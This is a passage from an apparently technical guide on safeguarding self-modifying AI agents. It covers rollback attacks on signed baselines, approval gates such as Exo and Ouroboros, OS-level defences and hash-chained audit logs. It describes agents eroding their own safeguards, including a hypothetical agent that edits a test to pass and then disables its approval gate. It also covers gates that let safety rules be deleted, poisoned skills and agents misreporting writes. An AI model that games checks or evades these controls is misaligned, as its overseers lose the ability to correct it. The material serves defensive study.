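A signature on an old baseline remains valid after a newer one replaces it. Suppose version 41 of config.json gave the agent access to a folder, and the user removed that access in version 42. If a compromised agent has kept version 41 and its signed baseline, it can restore both. Every digest will then match, and the signature will be valid.

Software update systems have the same problem. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this a rollback attack and describes two related attacks. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the same version so that the client never learns of a newer one. In a mix-and-match attack, the client receives files that never existed together, such as the config.json of version 42 and the rules.md of version 43.

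The specification of The Update Framework has the client make several checks before it releases a file to the application:

1. Enough trusted keys have signed the metadata, the file that describes the update.
2. Its version number is not lower than the last one that the client accepted.
3. Its expiry date has not passed, which limits how long a freeze attack can last.
4. The hashes of the downloaded files match those in the metadata.

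The framework spreads this information over several signed files. One lists the hashes of the software, another lists the current versions of such lists, and a third, which an automated process repeatedly re-signs, points to the newest state. Only the key for the third file has to be online, and someone who steals it can't use it to approve new software. An agent with two settings files needs only one signed list containing a version number, an expiry date and the digests of both files. A shorter validity period protects better against freezing, but the agent can't start if the list expires while the signing service is down.

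The harness has to keep the highest accepted version number where the agent can't change it. A legitimate rollback then needs a new version number. If the gate approved version 43 and the new limit causes trouble, pointing `current` back to folder 42 would fail the version check, so the gate signs a version 44 with the old contents. The ledger of Zhu and Wang similarly treats a restored agent as a new installation.

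Version numbers also create a risk, because an attacker who gets the harness to accept a very high one can make every later genuine baseline look old. The Update Framework protects its most important file, which lists the trusted keys, by requiring each new version number to be exactly one higher than the last. A client that has been offline must therefore go through every version it missed. That is little work for an agent's baseline, which might change a few times a day.

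A check can also be present in the code and do nothing. Vulners' *CVE-2022-29173* describes how go-tuf, a Go implementation of the framework, compared the versions of most new metadata with zero instead of the last accepted version, so the comparison always passed until version 0.3.0 fixed it. atomwrite returns a digest with every read and write, and can refuse a write if the file no longer has the digest the agent expects. Until a fix in June 2026, its write command silently skipped this comparison when the agent ran the command from outside the project folder. Neither fault would show up in normal use, so the people who install a checker should give it an altered file and an old signed baseline and check that it rejects both.

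### Alerts from an agent that edits its own files

A matching hash shows only that the content is what someone approved, so the mistaken limit of 60000 passes every drift check once someone has approved it.

A mismatch is just as hard to interpret when the agent changes its files routinely. In 150 of the 236 harmless runs that Chen and colleagues recorded, the agent changed at least one self-state file. Coding sessions changed an average of 0.15 files or groups of files, while operations sessions changed 2.09. The researchers chose these tasks for contrast, so the overall share of runs with changes isn't an estimate for agents in general.

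Suppose an agent makes legitimate edits in half of its runs, and one run in 1,000 contains a malicious change. The checker raises an alert whenever a file differs from the baseline. Let p be the share of malicious runs and f the share of the other runs that raise an alert. The share of alerts that are real is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.002.

At that rate, 1,000 runs produce about 500 alerts, of which one is real. Checking each alert for two minutes would take nearly 17 hours. Even if one run in 100 were malicious, only about 2% of the alerts would be real. People stop reading such alerts. Kim and Spafford warned in 1993 that long reports hide the important entries.

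Lehti and colleagues advise leaving files that change often out of the baseline. This works for system logs, but for an agent it would exclude MEMORY.md and possibly rules.md, the files an attacker would most like to change. Tripwire and AIDE can also accept a file that only grows, but they would then also accept a malicious line added to rules.md.

It is better to lower f by updating the baseline as part of each approved change, so that only changes that bypassed approval raise an alert. If harmless changes bypass approval in one run in 100, perhaps because the user edits a file by hand, 1,000 runs produce about 11 alerts, one of them real, which is few enough for a person to investigate properly. But the checker then depends entirely on the approval gate, because it raises no alert for a malicious line that the agent submits in the normal way and the gate accepts.

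## Deciding whether a change may take effect

Suppose the agent edits not just its settings but also the function in its harness that starts commands, and misspells a variable name. The write is atomic and the digest matches what the agent meant to save, but after the next restart every command fails. The agent can't repair the fault because it needs to run commands to do so. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) calls this fate-sharing. If the same program does the work and the repairs, one bad edit can disable both. An edit can also delete the agent's history, and with it the evidence of what went wrong.

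A change therefore needs a decision after the agent has finished writing it and before it takes effect. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this admission control. It decides whether this source and this author may influence the agent's later input in this lasting form, which is a stricter test than relevance. A line copied from a stranger's web page can be relevant to timeouts and still not belong in rules.md.

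Like the other safeguards, the gate has to be outside the agent's write access. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval that governed that tool. Each edit can pass for an improvement, and after the last one the tool no longer needs anyone's approval. If the gate reads its rules from config.json, the agent can raise the limit and switch off the gate in a single write.

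### What the operating system can decide

Every write to a file goes through the operating system, so it seems a natural place to decide whether a change may take effect. Chen and colleagues assumed that hostile text had already taken control of the agent, and tested what the operating system could still prevent, detect or undo.

The researchers classified attacks by target (instructions, memory or configuration), by method (changing content, adding it, deleting it or making the file unreadable) and by size, from a few bytes to a whole file, which gave 23 types after they excluded some combinations. They collected 55 attack runs on a small agent modelled on OpenClaw. In 35 of them, text planted in a message, a file or a tool's output led the model to write something lasting. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the harmful file operation directly under the agent's account. For comparison,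 they recorded 60 ordinary runs, three each of 20 tasks in programming, research, operations and general assistance.

The prevention test covered six ways of changing MEMORY.md: overwriting it, appending to it, emptying it, renaming another file over it, deleting it, and restoring write permission before writing.

| Protection | Blocked | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file, owned by the agent's account | 3 of 6 | Renaming over it, deleting it, restoring write permission |
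| Read-only file, owned by the administrator | 4 of 6 | Renaming over it, deleting it |
| Immutable flag | 6 of 6 | None |
| AppArmor | 6 of 6 | None |
| Landlock | 6 of 6 | None |

The immutable flag blocks every change to a file until an administrator removes the flag. AppArmor and Landlock, both parts of Linux, restrict what particular programs may do. All three also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because it came from the same account as the attack and used the same kind of write.

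AppArmor and Landlock restrict only the processes they are set up for, so they can confine the agent while a gate running under another principal makes the approved writes. Chen and colleagues suggest a trusted program that handles updates, a separate phase in which updates are allowed, or different rights for different parts of self-state, but they did not build any of these.

Their results for detection show why an alarm can't replace the decision:

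| Detector | What it examines | Attack runs flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changes to files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| A decision tree | Size and timing of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

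The smaller totals count only the runs that a method could assess. AIDE's false alarms all came from the 32 ordinary runs in which the agent changed its own files. The decision tree raised few false alarms but could assess fewer than half of the attacks. The monitoring data also showed which file had changed and which process wrote it in all 21 attacks selected for this test, and in all 21 matching harmless runs. These details are useful in a log, but they don't help a gate tell a good change from a bad one.

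Only the backups kept under a separate principal survived deliberate destruction. In a further test of eight attacks, they restored the files byte for byte.

These experiments used one agent implementation on Linux, and the prevention tests used only one file. The percentages will probably differ on other systems, but legitimate updates will probably still be hard to tell from malicious ones.

### Exo: a protected layer under an editable one

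Exo is an open-source harness that lets its agent rewrite most of the harness while working on a task. The editable layer, called the executor, contains the prompts, the tools, the memory handling, the code that selects what the model sees, and the agent's strategy for improving itself. The agent edits the executor's source with its ordinary file tools.

The protected layer holds the agent's history, earlier versions of its stored data, the credentials, the interface to the sandbox, and the gate, which Exo calls the guardian. This layer has about 20,000 lines of code, while the executor starts with about 1,000.

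Krentsel and colleagues describe the state at step t as sₜ = (dₜ, eₜ, πₜ). Here dₜ is the durable data, eₜ is the sandbox with its files and processes, and πₜ is the active executor with its configuration. Two rules apply to every step. The history rule is

H(dₜ) ≼ H(dₜ₊₁)

where H is the record of messages, tool calls, results and executor replacements, and ≼ means "is a prefix of". The history after a step must begin with the whole history before it. If there are 500 entries, the agent can cause entry 501 to be added but can't alter entry 137. Memory and task files may change, but the protected layer keeps their earlier versions.

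The replacement rule is

πₜ₊₁ = π′ if G(sₜ, π′) = 1, and πₜ otherwise

where π′ is the new executor that the agent proposes and G is the guardian. The agent may write any π′ it likes, because the old executor stays active until G returns 1.

By default, G returns 1 if the new executor builds. If the misspelled variable makes the build fail, the working harness stays in place and the agent can correct its mistake. A timeout of 60000 builds, so G returns 1 for it.

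History survives any number of edits, however the agent chooses them. The proof is by induction, since the property holds at the start and no permitted step breaks it. The same argument shows that every installed executor passed the guardian's check when it was installed. That result is only as useful as the check, and Krentsel and colleagues say that a successful build guarantees neither correct behaviour nor improvement.

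The proof also assumes that every operation on protected data goes through the protected layer. Exo's development configuration does not enforce this and leaves much of the system writable. An executor can also build successfully and then hang, and something with independent authority must then stop it and start another.

Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a guardian could also have a model inspect the change, try the change in a copy of the environment or ask a person to approve it. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a way to reduce the computation needed for trials. The runtime ActiveGraph records every model response, so a copy of a run can reuse the responses from before the change and call the model only for later steps. Comparing the copy with the original would show what the change did. Nakajima proposes this as a test for self-modification but has not evaluated it.

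### Ouroboros: a review tied to exact content

Ouroboros, the harness behind Hope, puts changes to its own code through a stricter procedure. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe the path to a commit:

1. A program checks version numbers, data boundaries and file sizes.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the staged diff, the exact set of changes waiting to be committed.
3. A panel of several models reviews the diff against the agent's constitution, a document of principles that ordinary write tools can't change. If too few reviewers answer, the result can't count as a clean pass.
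4. The program computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if it has changed.
5. The commit takes place.

Any change to the staged file between review and commit voids the review. Suppose the panel approves a limit of 60, and another session changes it to 60000 in the staged file before the commit. The fingerprint taken at commit no longer matches the one taken at review, so the commit fails and the agent has to request a new review. Without this check, the approval would apply to whatever the file contained at commit.

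The commit still comes a moment after the second fingerprint. A gate can close this gap as a drift check does, by installing the same bytes it reviewed.

The owner decides how much the agent may change. In "light" mode, it can't edit its repository. In "advanced" mode, it can make ordinary edits but can't touch the files that govern it. In "pro" mode, it can change those too, subject to review. A separate setting determines whether another reviewer reads the whole repository, which matters when a change relies on a file outside the diff. For example, if the agent submits only the new line in rules.md, reviewers who see only that line can't know that the limit in config.json is still 30.

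By August 2026, Hope had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and the panel had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many of the blocked changes would have done harm, or how many approved ones later had to be reversed, so the rate doesn't show whether the panel blocks the right changes. They also acknowledge that model reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. If the agent mistakes seconds for milliseconds, a reviewer built on a similar model may well do the same.

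Some controls are outside the review. The agent can't raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. A supervising program reads the operator's stop command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes. Exo would need a supervisor like this to handle an executor that hangs. Switching models also counts as a change to be audited, because a different model may refuse fewer requests or cost far more even if the rest of the harness stays the same.

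Restoring an earlier reviewed version needs no new review, which makes recovery quick but leaves the problem of revoked permissions unsolved.

### The Self-Healing Harness: tests on recorded cases

A test can measure some of the effects that a review only predicts. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that scores the agent's work after each turn and notifies the agent when the scores stall or drop. The agent then writes a rule to prevent the failure, much like the new line in rules.md. The rule applies provisionally during a test and becomes permanent only if it passes.

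The gate replays up to three recorded sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent had done well on at least some measures. It then compares the new scores, which run from 0 to 1, with the old ones. If Δⱼ(s) is the change in measure j in session s, the rule must satisfy two conditions:

- Δⱼ(s) ≥ 0.05 in at least one failed session, for the measure that the rule is meant to improve
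- Δⱼ(s) > −0.05 in every replayed session, for every measure

In the running example, a failed session would be one where the harness stopped the tests after 30 seconds. A rule to skip the slow tests might fix that failure, but it would be rejected if it lowered the score in a protected session that depended on those tests.

Such trade-offs were common. Across 16 runs with four models on three benchmarks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay caused 383 of the rejections, and in 211 of those (55%) the rule fixed the failure it was written for but made a protected session worse. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The true number of harmful rules is probably higher, because the gate checked at most two protected sessions each time.

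When replay isn't possible, the gate checks whether the failure becomes rarer over the next three sessions. This test is much weaker because it involves no protected sessions. If there are no earlier sessions to compare with, the gate counts the earlier failure rate as 100%, so a rule passes if the failure is absent from even one of the three. The gate accepted all 70 proposed rules on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was unavailable.

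Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the agent initially scored 0.017 points higher than the same agent without the harness. It ended 0.016 points lower, as its active rules grew from 13 to 70. A further check that replayed recorded cases against the whole rule set didn't prevent this. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules competed for the model's attention or contradicted one another, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

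The agents with the harness had higher average scores in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. The researchers didn't run a version that accepted every rule without testing it, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the gate.

The design also assumes that the agent isn't adversarial. The agent can't edit the gate, the scoring program or the recorded sessions, but Tayebati and colleagues don't defend against an agent that stores its behaviour somewhere else, manipulates the scores or writes a rule whose harm the scores don't measure. An agent following instructions from a malicious web page could do any of these. A malicious rule could also cause harm before the gate rejects it, because rules apply while they are being tested.

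### What gets past each gate

| Design | What it checks | Who decides | Cost | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exo, by default | Whether the new executor builds | A program in the protected layer | One build | Any mistake that builds |
| Ouroboros | The exact diff, and optionally the whole repository | Several models, within limits set by the owner | Several model calls per attempt | Mistakes that the reviewers share with the agent |
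| Self-Healing Harness | Scores on up to five recorded sessions | A program outside the agent, using scores that come largely from models | 1.72 times the spending and 1.7 to 7 times the running time, for the whole harness | Harm that the scores or sessions don't cover |

The mistaken limit of 60000 would pass Exo's default check, though the Ouroboros panel might notice it. If the Self-Healing Harness tested settings the way it tests rules, it would probably accept this limit, because the slow test suite would now finish and the protected sessions would run as before. Its tests would reveal the problem only if they included a recorded session in which a command hangs. A simple program that rejects any "timeout_sec" above, say, 600 would catch this mistake every time.

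None of these checks covers where a change came from, which matters most when hostile text prompted the change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes an experiment called PoisonedEvolution, in which an attacker plants records for an agent to turn into skills (reusable instructions for later tasks). A preliminary gate that required evidence from diverse sources blocked all 25 skills that were based on a single cluster of records. The experiment tested only one setting, and an attacker who can plant text in several places would be harder to stop this way.

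A gate that relies on scores can also let an agent's safeguards wear away. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave an agent four overlapping instructions against using another person's login details, such as recording who owns each password and checking that the owner is the person who made the request. When one of these instructions is enough to prevent misuse, deleting another has almost no effect that a test can detect.

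In most of the 411 runs, each step proposed deleting one safeguard, and a gate decided whether to allow it. On AppWorld, a gate that accepted any rise in the number of solved tasks left the agent unprotected in five of six runs. A gate that required a statistically significant rise left it unprotected in none of six, because the deletions there brought no real gain.

The significance test failed where safeguards got in the way of the work. In a simulated operations service with a tight limit on steps, deleting safeguards made the agent much more successful, and the stricter gate allowed protection to be lost in seven of twelve runs with the main model. Testing on more tasks made this worse, because a larger test also detects smaller gains. At one level of interference from the safeguards, all six agents kept their protection when each decision used 20 tasks and lost it when each used 40.

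Checking directly for harm didn't solve the problem either. One gate examined every trap task in its sample and still accepted three deletions in a row. The resulting agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with its own model, and in 57.5% when the researchers moved it to a weaker one. Two measures preserved the overlap between safeguards: making the safety instructions read-only, and testing each proposed version with one safeguard removed at a time. The read-only option is easier for an agent's rules.md, because the safety rules can go into a separate file that the gate never lets the agent change.

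*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposed changes may be arbitrary programs that refer to themselves, no gate that always finishes can both accept every improvement and reject every other change. Adding randomness or hiding the gate from the agent doesn't help. A gate can do both if the evaluation is bounded and the number of proposals is finite, but only for the score it measures. The paper also shows that this score can rise in every round while the true score falls.

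Whoever installs a gate should therefore try it on changes whose value they already know. *Cortex* (2026), which describes a system for improving a coding agent's skills and rules, reports such a trial, in which the gates were not well calibrated. They failed to keep two of four skills known to be good, because the agent never opened those skills during the test. In another test, a rule broke a task that had worked without it, and the scoring script only flagged the test for a rerun.

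### Whether gates slow useful change

Gates take time and money, and they reject some good changes. An agent that has to wait for approval can't learn as fast as one that edits its files freely, and the user may well switch off a slow gate.

Krentsel and colleagues' cost figures partly address this. On AppWorld, Exo learned on 50 tasks and then attempted 100 related ones without further feedback. It passed 96.9% of those, the same as an otherwise identical agent that couldn't edit its harness. Exo cost $0.141 per task, compared with $0.359 for the other agent. Including the cost of learning, the total fell from $57.36 to $32.70. Model costs also fell by 35% on SREGym, a benchmark of faults in running services, and by 14% on a series of programming tasks.

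Exo also did well on long tasks in an online game based on RuneScape. It spent $3.71 training a character's combat skills to the maximum, compared with $7.26 for the coding agent Codex and $7.95 for another agent, Pi. After ten minutes Exo had spent more than either, because it was building a combat tool. When the agents repeated the task on new accounts and kept what they had learned, Exo spent $1.92, Codex $6.87 and Pi $10.89. Each figure comes from a single run.

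Self-editing didn't always save money. Quests have little in common with one another, and completing them cost Exo $0.28 per quest point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi. With the weaker model gpt-5-mini on AppWorld, the agent made few edits and didn't reuse the tools it had built. Its costs were about the same as without self-editing.

So an agent can adapt profitably while its history and the replacement of its code are under outside control. But the guardian in Exo checks only that the code builds, which takes little time. Krentsel and colleagues also didn't compare it with an Exo that had no guardian, so their figures can't show that a demanding gate would add little time or expense. Tayebati and colleagues' measurements are more relevant. Total spending across their 16 comparisons rose from $177 to $304, and a typical AppWorld task took nearly two minutes instead of about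 17 seconds. Most of the delay came from scoring every turn while the agent waited, so it doesn't apply to a gate that runs only when the agent proposes a change.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of an agent with and without a gate on its changes. The agent wrote new skills after each of five rounds of command-line tasks. Without a gate, it improved until the third round and then lost most of the gain, finishing 2 percentage points above its first-round result. With a gate, it gained a little less at first, because the gate also rejected some harmless skills. But it improved in every round and finished 10 points above the ungated agent's best result, with about a fifth as many skills. The final test had only 25 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

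The gate checked each skill's format, tested it on separate tasks and used a model to look for invented facts and unsafe advice. It then admitted only skills that improved results in combination with the others. Removing the bad skills from the ungated agent afterwards recovered only 17% of what it had lost, because the agent had written later skills while it could see the bad ones. For changes of this kind, rolling back later is a poor substitute for a gate.

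The amount of compute a gate uses depends mainly on the order of its checks. In one run of the system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the models used about 15,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) to devise and review an improvement, and about 45 million to test it on a hundred cases. A gate should run mechanical checks first, since they take almost no compute, and run full tests only on changes that pass.

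In the running example, a program can check in milliseconds that config.json parses, that the limit is between 1 and 600, and that rules.md doesn't rely on a longer limit than config.json allows. A model can then read both files together, and replaying one earlier test session would take about a minute. The agent can keep working under the old limit during these checks. A person should decide on any change that widens the agent's permissions, whatever its test results, because better scores don't show that the agent should have more access.

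## Recording each change in a hash chain

Suppose the gate has accepted the change and the harness now uses version 43. In six weeks, someone may ask who raised the limit and why. Snapshots and baselines hold only files and digests, so this information has to be in a log with a structured record for each change, called an audit envelope.

### What one record contains

This is the record for the running example. As before, short names such as c60 stand for SHA-256 digests.

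| Field | Value for the timeout change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 2 | Fixes the order and exposes gaps |
| Time | 2026-12-01T10:00:20Z | Dates the change by the log writer's clock |
| Requested by | Agent, session A, during the user's task "run the tests" | Names who or what started the change |
| Change | "timeout_sec" from 30 to 60; one new line in rules.md | Lets a person understand it |
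| Digests before | config.json c30, rules.md r-old | Identify the exact old files |
| Digests after | config.json c60, rules.md r-new | Identify the exact new files |
| Snapshot | s-42 | Points to the copy to restore |
| Approval | The user, for c60 and r-new | Ties the consent to exact content |
| Gate verdict | Accepted; four checks passed | Lists the checks and their outcomes |
| Result | Version 43 in use; read-back check passed | Records what happened after the verdict |
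| Versions | Harness, model, gate rules, record format | Lets someone repeat the checks later |

For the "requested by" field, the operating system can supply only the account, which doesn't show where the idea for the change came from. The harness should also record the session, the user's request and any outside pages the session had read. The pages don't prove what caused the change, but they give an investigator a place to start.

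Each record needs a separate field for the result because an accepted change can still fail. The program that wrote the files should fill in that field from the read-back check, since an agent may report a write that never happened. Rejected changes need records too, so that people can notice when an agent keeps trying the same forbidden edit.

The digest of config.json after one change must also match its digest before the next. If record 2 lists c60 as the digest after its change and record 3 lists a different digest before its change, someone changed the file without leaving a record.

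### One fixed encoding

A hash function works on bytes, so these two lines have different digests although most programs read them as the same data:

```
{"limit": 60, "file": "config.json"}
{"file":"config.json","limit":60.0}
```

Many programs parse JSON and write it out again with their own formatting. If a database does this to the log, every digest stops matching even though nobody has tampered with the log. The writer and the verifier therefore have to agree on one encoding, usually called the canonical encoding.

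Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one for JSON. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts field names at every level and writes the result in UTF-8. It also has rules for three less obvious cases:

- **Numbers.** Each number has one form, so 60.0 and 6e1 both become 60. JCS treats numbers as double-precision values, which can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion). Two long snapshot numbers could round to the same value and give the same digest, so the specification recommends storing such numbers as text.
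- **Unicode.** The é in a file called café.md can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. JCS keeps whichever form it receives. A program that converts one into the other on the way breaks the digest, although the name looks the same on screen.
- **Repeated names.** An object may not contain the same field name twice. Otherwise one program could read the first "requested_by" and another the last.

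CBOR, a compact binary format, also has a standard deterministic encoding that writes whole numbers in their shortest form and keys in a fixed order. The application still has to decide whether 60 and 60.0 count as the same value. CBOR suits records with a lot of raw binary data, but people need a tool to read them.

A log can also avoid the problem by keeping the exact bytes that the writer hashed and never rewriting them. This works well for a text file with one record per line, as long as no other program reformats it.

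### The chain and three entries

A hash chain includes the digest of each entry in the computation for the next:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is SHA-256, i is the sequence number, entryᵢ is the encoded record, and ‖ means concatenation. The starting value h₀ can be 32 zero bytes.

The encoding must show where each part ends. If a program writes the entry number as ordinary digits directly before the text, entry 1 with the text "2 files changed" and entry 12 with the text " files changed" both become "12 files changed". Fixed lengths prevent this. If the digest always takes 32 bytes and the entry number always takes 8, everything after byte 40 is the record. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) uses a similar formula with the digest at the end and argues that the digest's fixed length keeps the parts distinct. A fixed-length digest is enough only if the encoding of the number also shows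 where the number ends.

Here is a log with three changes. In the first, the user removed a folder from the list of places where the agent may write, and in the third, the user undid the timeout change.

| i | Change | config.json | rules.md | Chain digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User removes a folder | c-folder → c30 | Unchanged | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ 1 ‖ e₁) |
| 2 | Agent raises the limit and adds a rule | c30 → c60 | r-old → r-new | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ 2 ‖ e₂) |
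| 3 | User restores the old files | c60 → c30 | r-new → r-old | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ 3 ‖ e₃) |

Each entry is stored with its own digest and its predecessor's. Now someone edits entry 2 so that the user, not the agent, appears to have asked for the longer limit. Call the edited record e₂′. What verification finds depends on how much else the editor changes:

1. If the editor changes only the record, H(h₁ ‖ 2 ‖ e₂′) doesn't equal the stored h₂, and verification fails at entry 2.
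2. If the editor also replaces h₂ with the matching digest h₂′, entry 2 passes. Entry 3 still gives h₂ as its predecessor, so verification fails there.
3. If the editor corrects the predecessor in entry 3 as well, H(h₂′ ‖ 3 ‖ e₃) doesn't equal the stored h₃, and verification still fails at entry 3.
4. If the editor recomputes h₃ too, the whole chain is valid again, and only a copy of the original h₃ outside the editor's reach can reveal the change.

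Deleting, swapping or inserting entries breaks the chain in similar ways. If a forger inserts an entry after entry 2 and gives it the correct predecessor hash h₂, the old entry 3 then follows the forgery but still points to h₂, and its number is wrong. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes 2,000 random trials, 500 each of edits, swaps, deletions and insertions, in which the verifier detected every change. This result follows from how the chain is constructed, so the trials mainly show that the program implements the chain correctly.

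Some logs store only the previous entry's digest with each entry, so they hold no digest to check the last entry against. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports tests on a log of 10,000 events, with alterations at ten positions. The plain chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final event. Storing each entry's own digest too, as in the table above, catches an edit to the last entry unless the editor also recomputes the digest.

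### Verifying the chain

aiAuthZ, a gateway that decides which tool calls an agent may make, has a chain of this kind. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, places the gateway on a machine for which the agent holds no credentials. The gateway adds a row to the log for every tool decision and every attempt to authenticate a user. Each row holds a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which covers the previous hash, the number and a canonical JSON encoding of the row's meaningful fields.

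The verifier starts from the known first value, recomputes every hash and reports the first break as a gap in the numbers, a wrong predecessor or a wrong row hash. This Python version follows the same steps:

```python
import hashlib, json

def entry_digest(prev, number, entry):
    text = json.dumps(entry, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"),
                      ensure_ascii=False, allow_nan=False)
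    return hashlib.sha256(prev                       # 32 bytes
                          + number.to_bytes(8, "big")
                          + text.encode("utf-8")).digest()

def first_break(rows):
    prev = bytes(32)                                 # h0
    for i, row in enumerate(rows, start=1):
        if row["number"] != i:
            return i, "missing number"
        if row["prev"] != prev:
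            return i, "wrong predecessor"
        if row["digest"] != entry_digest(prev, i, row["entry"]):
            return i, "wrong entry digest"
        prev = row["digest"]
    return None
```

These `json.dumps` settings should produce the same bytes as JCS if field names are plain English and entries contain no fractions or very large numbers.

A missing number in the sequence suggests a deleted row, and a wrong entry digest suggests an edited one. After finding a break, an investigator can restart the check from the next row's stored digest to see whether the damage affects one row or everything after it.

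A chain can also break without tampering. If two sessions finish a change at the same moment, both may read h₂ as the latest digest and both write an entry 3. The harness described in *enclawed* (2026) prevents this by queueing its log writes, which works within one process. Separate processes need the lock described earlier for config.json, and each has to hold it from before it reads the latest digest until it has written the new entry.

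A crash during a write can leave a partial entry at the end of the file. The log writer should move the fragment elsewhere for investigators, then continue the chain with an entry that explains what happened.

Like the baseline, the log has to be kept where the agent can't write to it. OpenParallax's *State Protection & Forensics* describes a log file, audit.jsonl, that the agent's process can't write to, and a command that recomputes the chain and lists any breaks.

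### Deleting private content

A log may contain personal data that someone later has to delete, such as a user's name in a line added to rules.md. Deleting that data would change the entry's digest and break the chain.

aiAuthZ solves this by hashing less. The private content sits in encrypted columns, and the row's hash covers only a digest of that content, along with the decision. After the retention period, a clean-up routine empties the encrypted columns and marks the row as redacted, but it never deletes the row. It also records the redaction as a new entry in the chain. The old row's hash is still correct because none of its inputs have changed.

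The digest that remains can reveal short or predictable content. If a deleted field held a phone number, anyone with the digest can hash every possible number until one matches. The writer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, and deleting that value together with the content.

In *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, the program replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, time and link to its predecessor. The next record's link no longer matches the changed content, so the tombstone must also include the original record's hash. The verifier accepts the break if that hash matches that link.

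This is weaker than aiAuthZ's method. The verifier can't recompute the original hash, because the content no longer exists, and no later hash covers the tombstone itself. Anyone who can write to the log could therefore replace a record they want to hide with a tombstone and claim that privacy law required it.

### What keys add

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the idea of linking hashes to Haber and Stornetta, who proposed it in 1991 for time-stamping documents. Their scheme linked each certificate to earlier ones, so a dishonest time-stamping service couldn't backdate a document without contradicting certificates its customers already held.

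A plain chain needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can recompute it. The standard HMAC construction mixes a secret key into the hash. *BioFirewall* (2026) offers HMAC as an option for its audit log and notes that this extends detection to an attacker who can write to the log but doesn't have the key. The agent must not be able to read or use this key, as with the key for signing a baseline.

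Verifying an HMAC requires the key that created it, and anyone with that key could forge entries, so the log proves little to an outsider. Kodathala acknowledges that it lacks the third-party proof of a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. One signature on h₃ covers all three entries, because h₃ depends on all of them. Sharif estimates that a signature takes one or two milliseconds, which is negligible for files that change a few times a day.

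A stolen key still lets an intruder rewrite everything the key protects. Schneier and Kelsey addressed this in the late 1990s for logs on machines that an attacker might take over. Their method replaces the key after each entry with a hash of itself, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds key 501 and can compute later keys from it, but nobody knows how to reverse the hash to recover earlier ones. A trusted party keeps the first key on another machine and can compute all the others from it to verify the log.

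| Method | Who can rewrite an old entry so that the chain verifies | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hashes | Anyone with write access | Anyone |
| HMAC with one key | Anyone with write access and the key | Holders of the key |
| Signed latest digest | Anyone with write access and the private key | Anyone with the public key |
| HMAC with keys replaced and erased | For entries before a break-in, only someone who also has the first key | Holders of the first key |

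Erasing a key protects the log only if every copy is erased. A snapshot of the file system or the whole machine may still contain an earlier version of the key file, so the snapshots that protect the agent's files can undo the log's protection.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

### A test of a keyed chain

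Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a keyed chain directly. The log stored signed human decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. The HMAC for each entry covered its sequence number, its content and the previous HMAC. In each trial, a program altered a log of ten entries in one of five ways and then ran the verifier:

- It changed a field in a middle entry.
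- It deleted the middle entry.
- It swapped the first two entries.
- It replaced an entry's HMAC with random characters.
- It forged the first entry's HMAC and copied the forged value into the second entry as its predecessor.

In 100 trials of each kind of alteration, the verifier caught all 500. In the last kind, the forged link looks continuous, but the verifier still rejects the first entry because nobody can compute a correct HMAC for it without the key.

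The perfect score is weak evidence that the verifier would catch harder attacks. A correct verifier should catch these alterations every time, so running the test 100 times adds little to running it once. None of the simulated attackers had the key. The test also didn't include removing the latest entries, which leaves a shorter chain that still verifies.

Fernandez also tested simultaneous writes. Sixteen threads each added 50 entries to one log under a lock, and all 800 verified afterwards.

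### Merkle trees for long logs

Suppose an outside auditor holds the latest digest of a log with a million entries and wants to check whether entry 2 belongs to it. With the chain defined above, the auditor has to recompute every digest from entry 2 to the end, which requires all the later entries. Sharif estimates 500 to 800 bytes for a basic record, so the auditor would need 500 to 800 MB of data.

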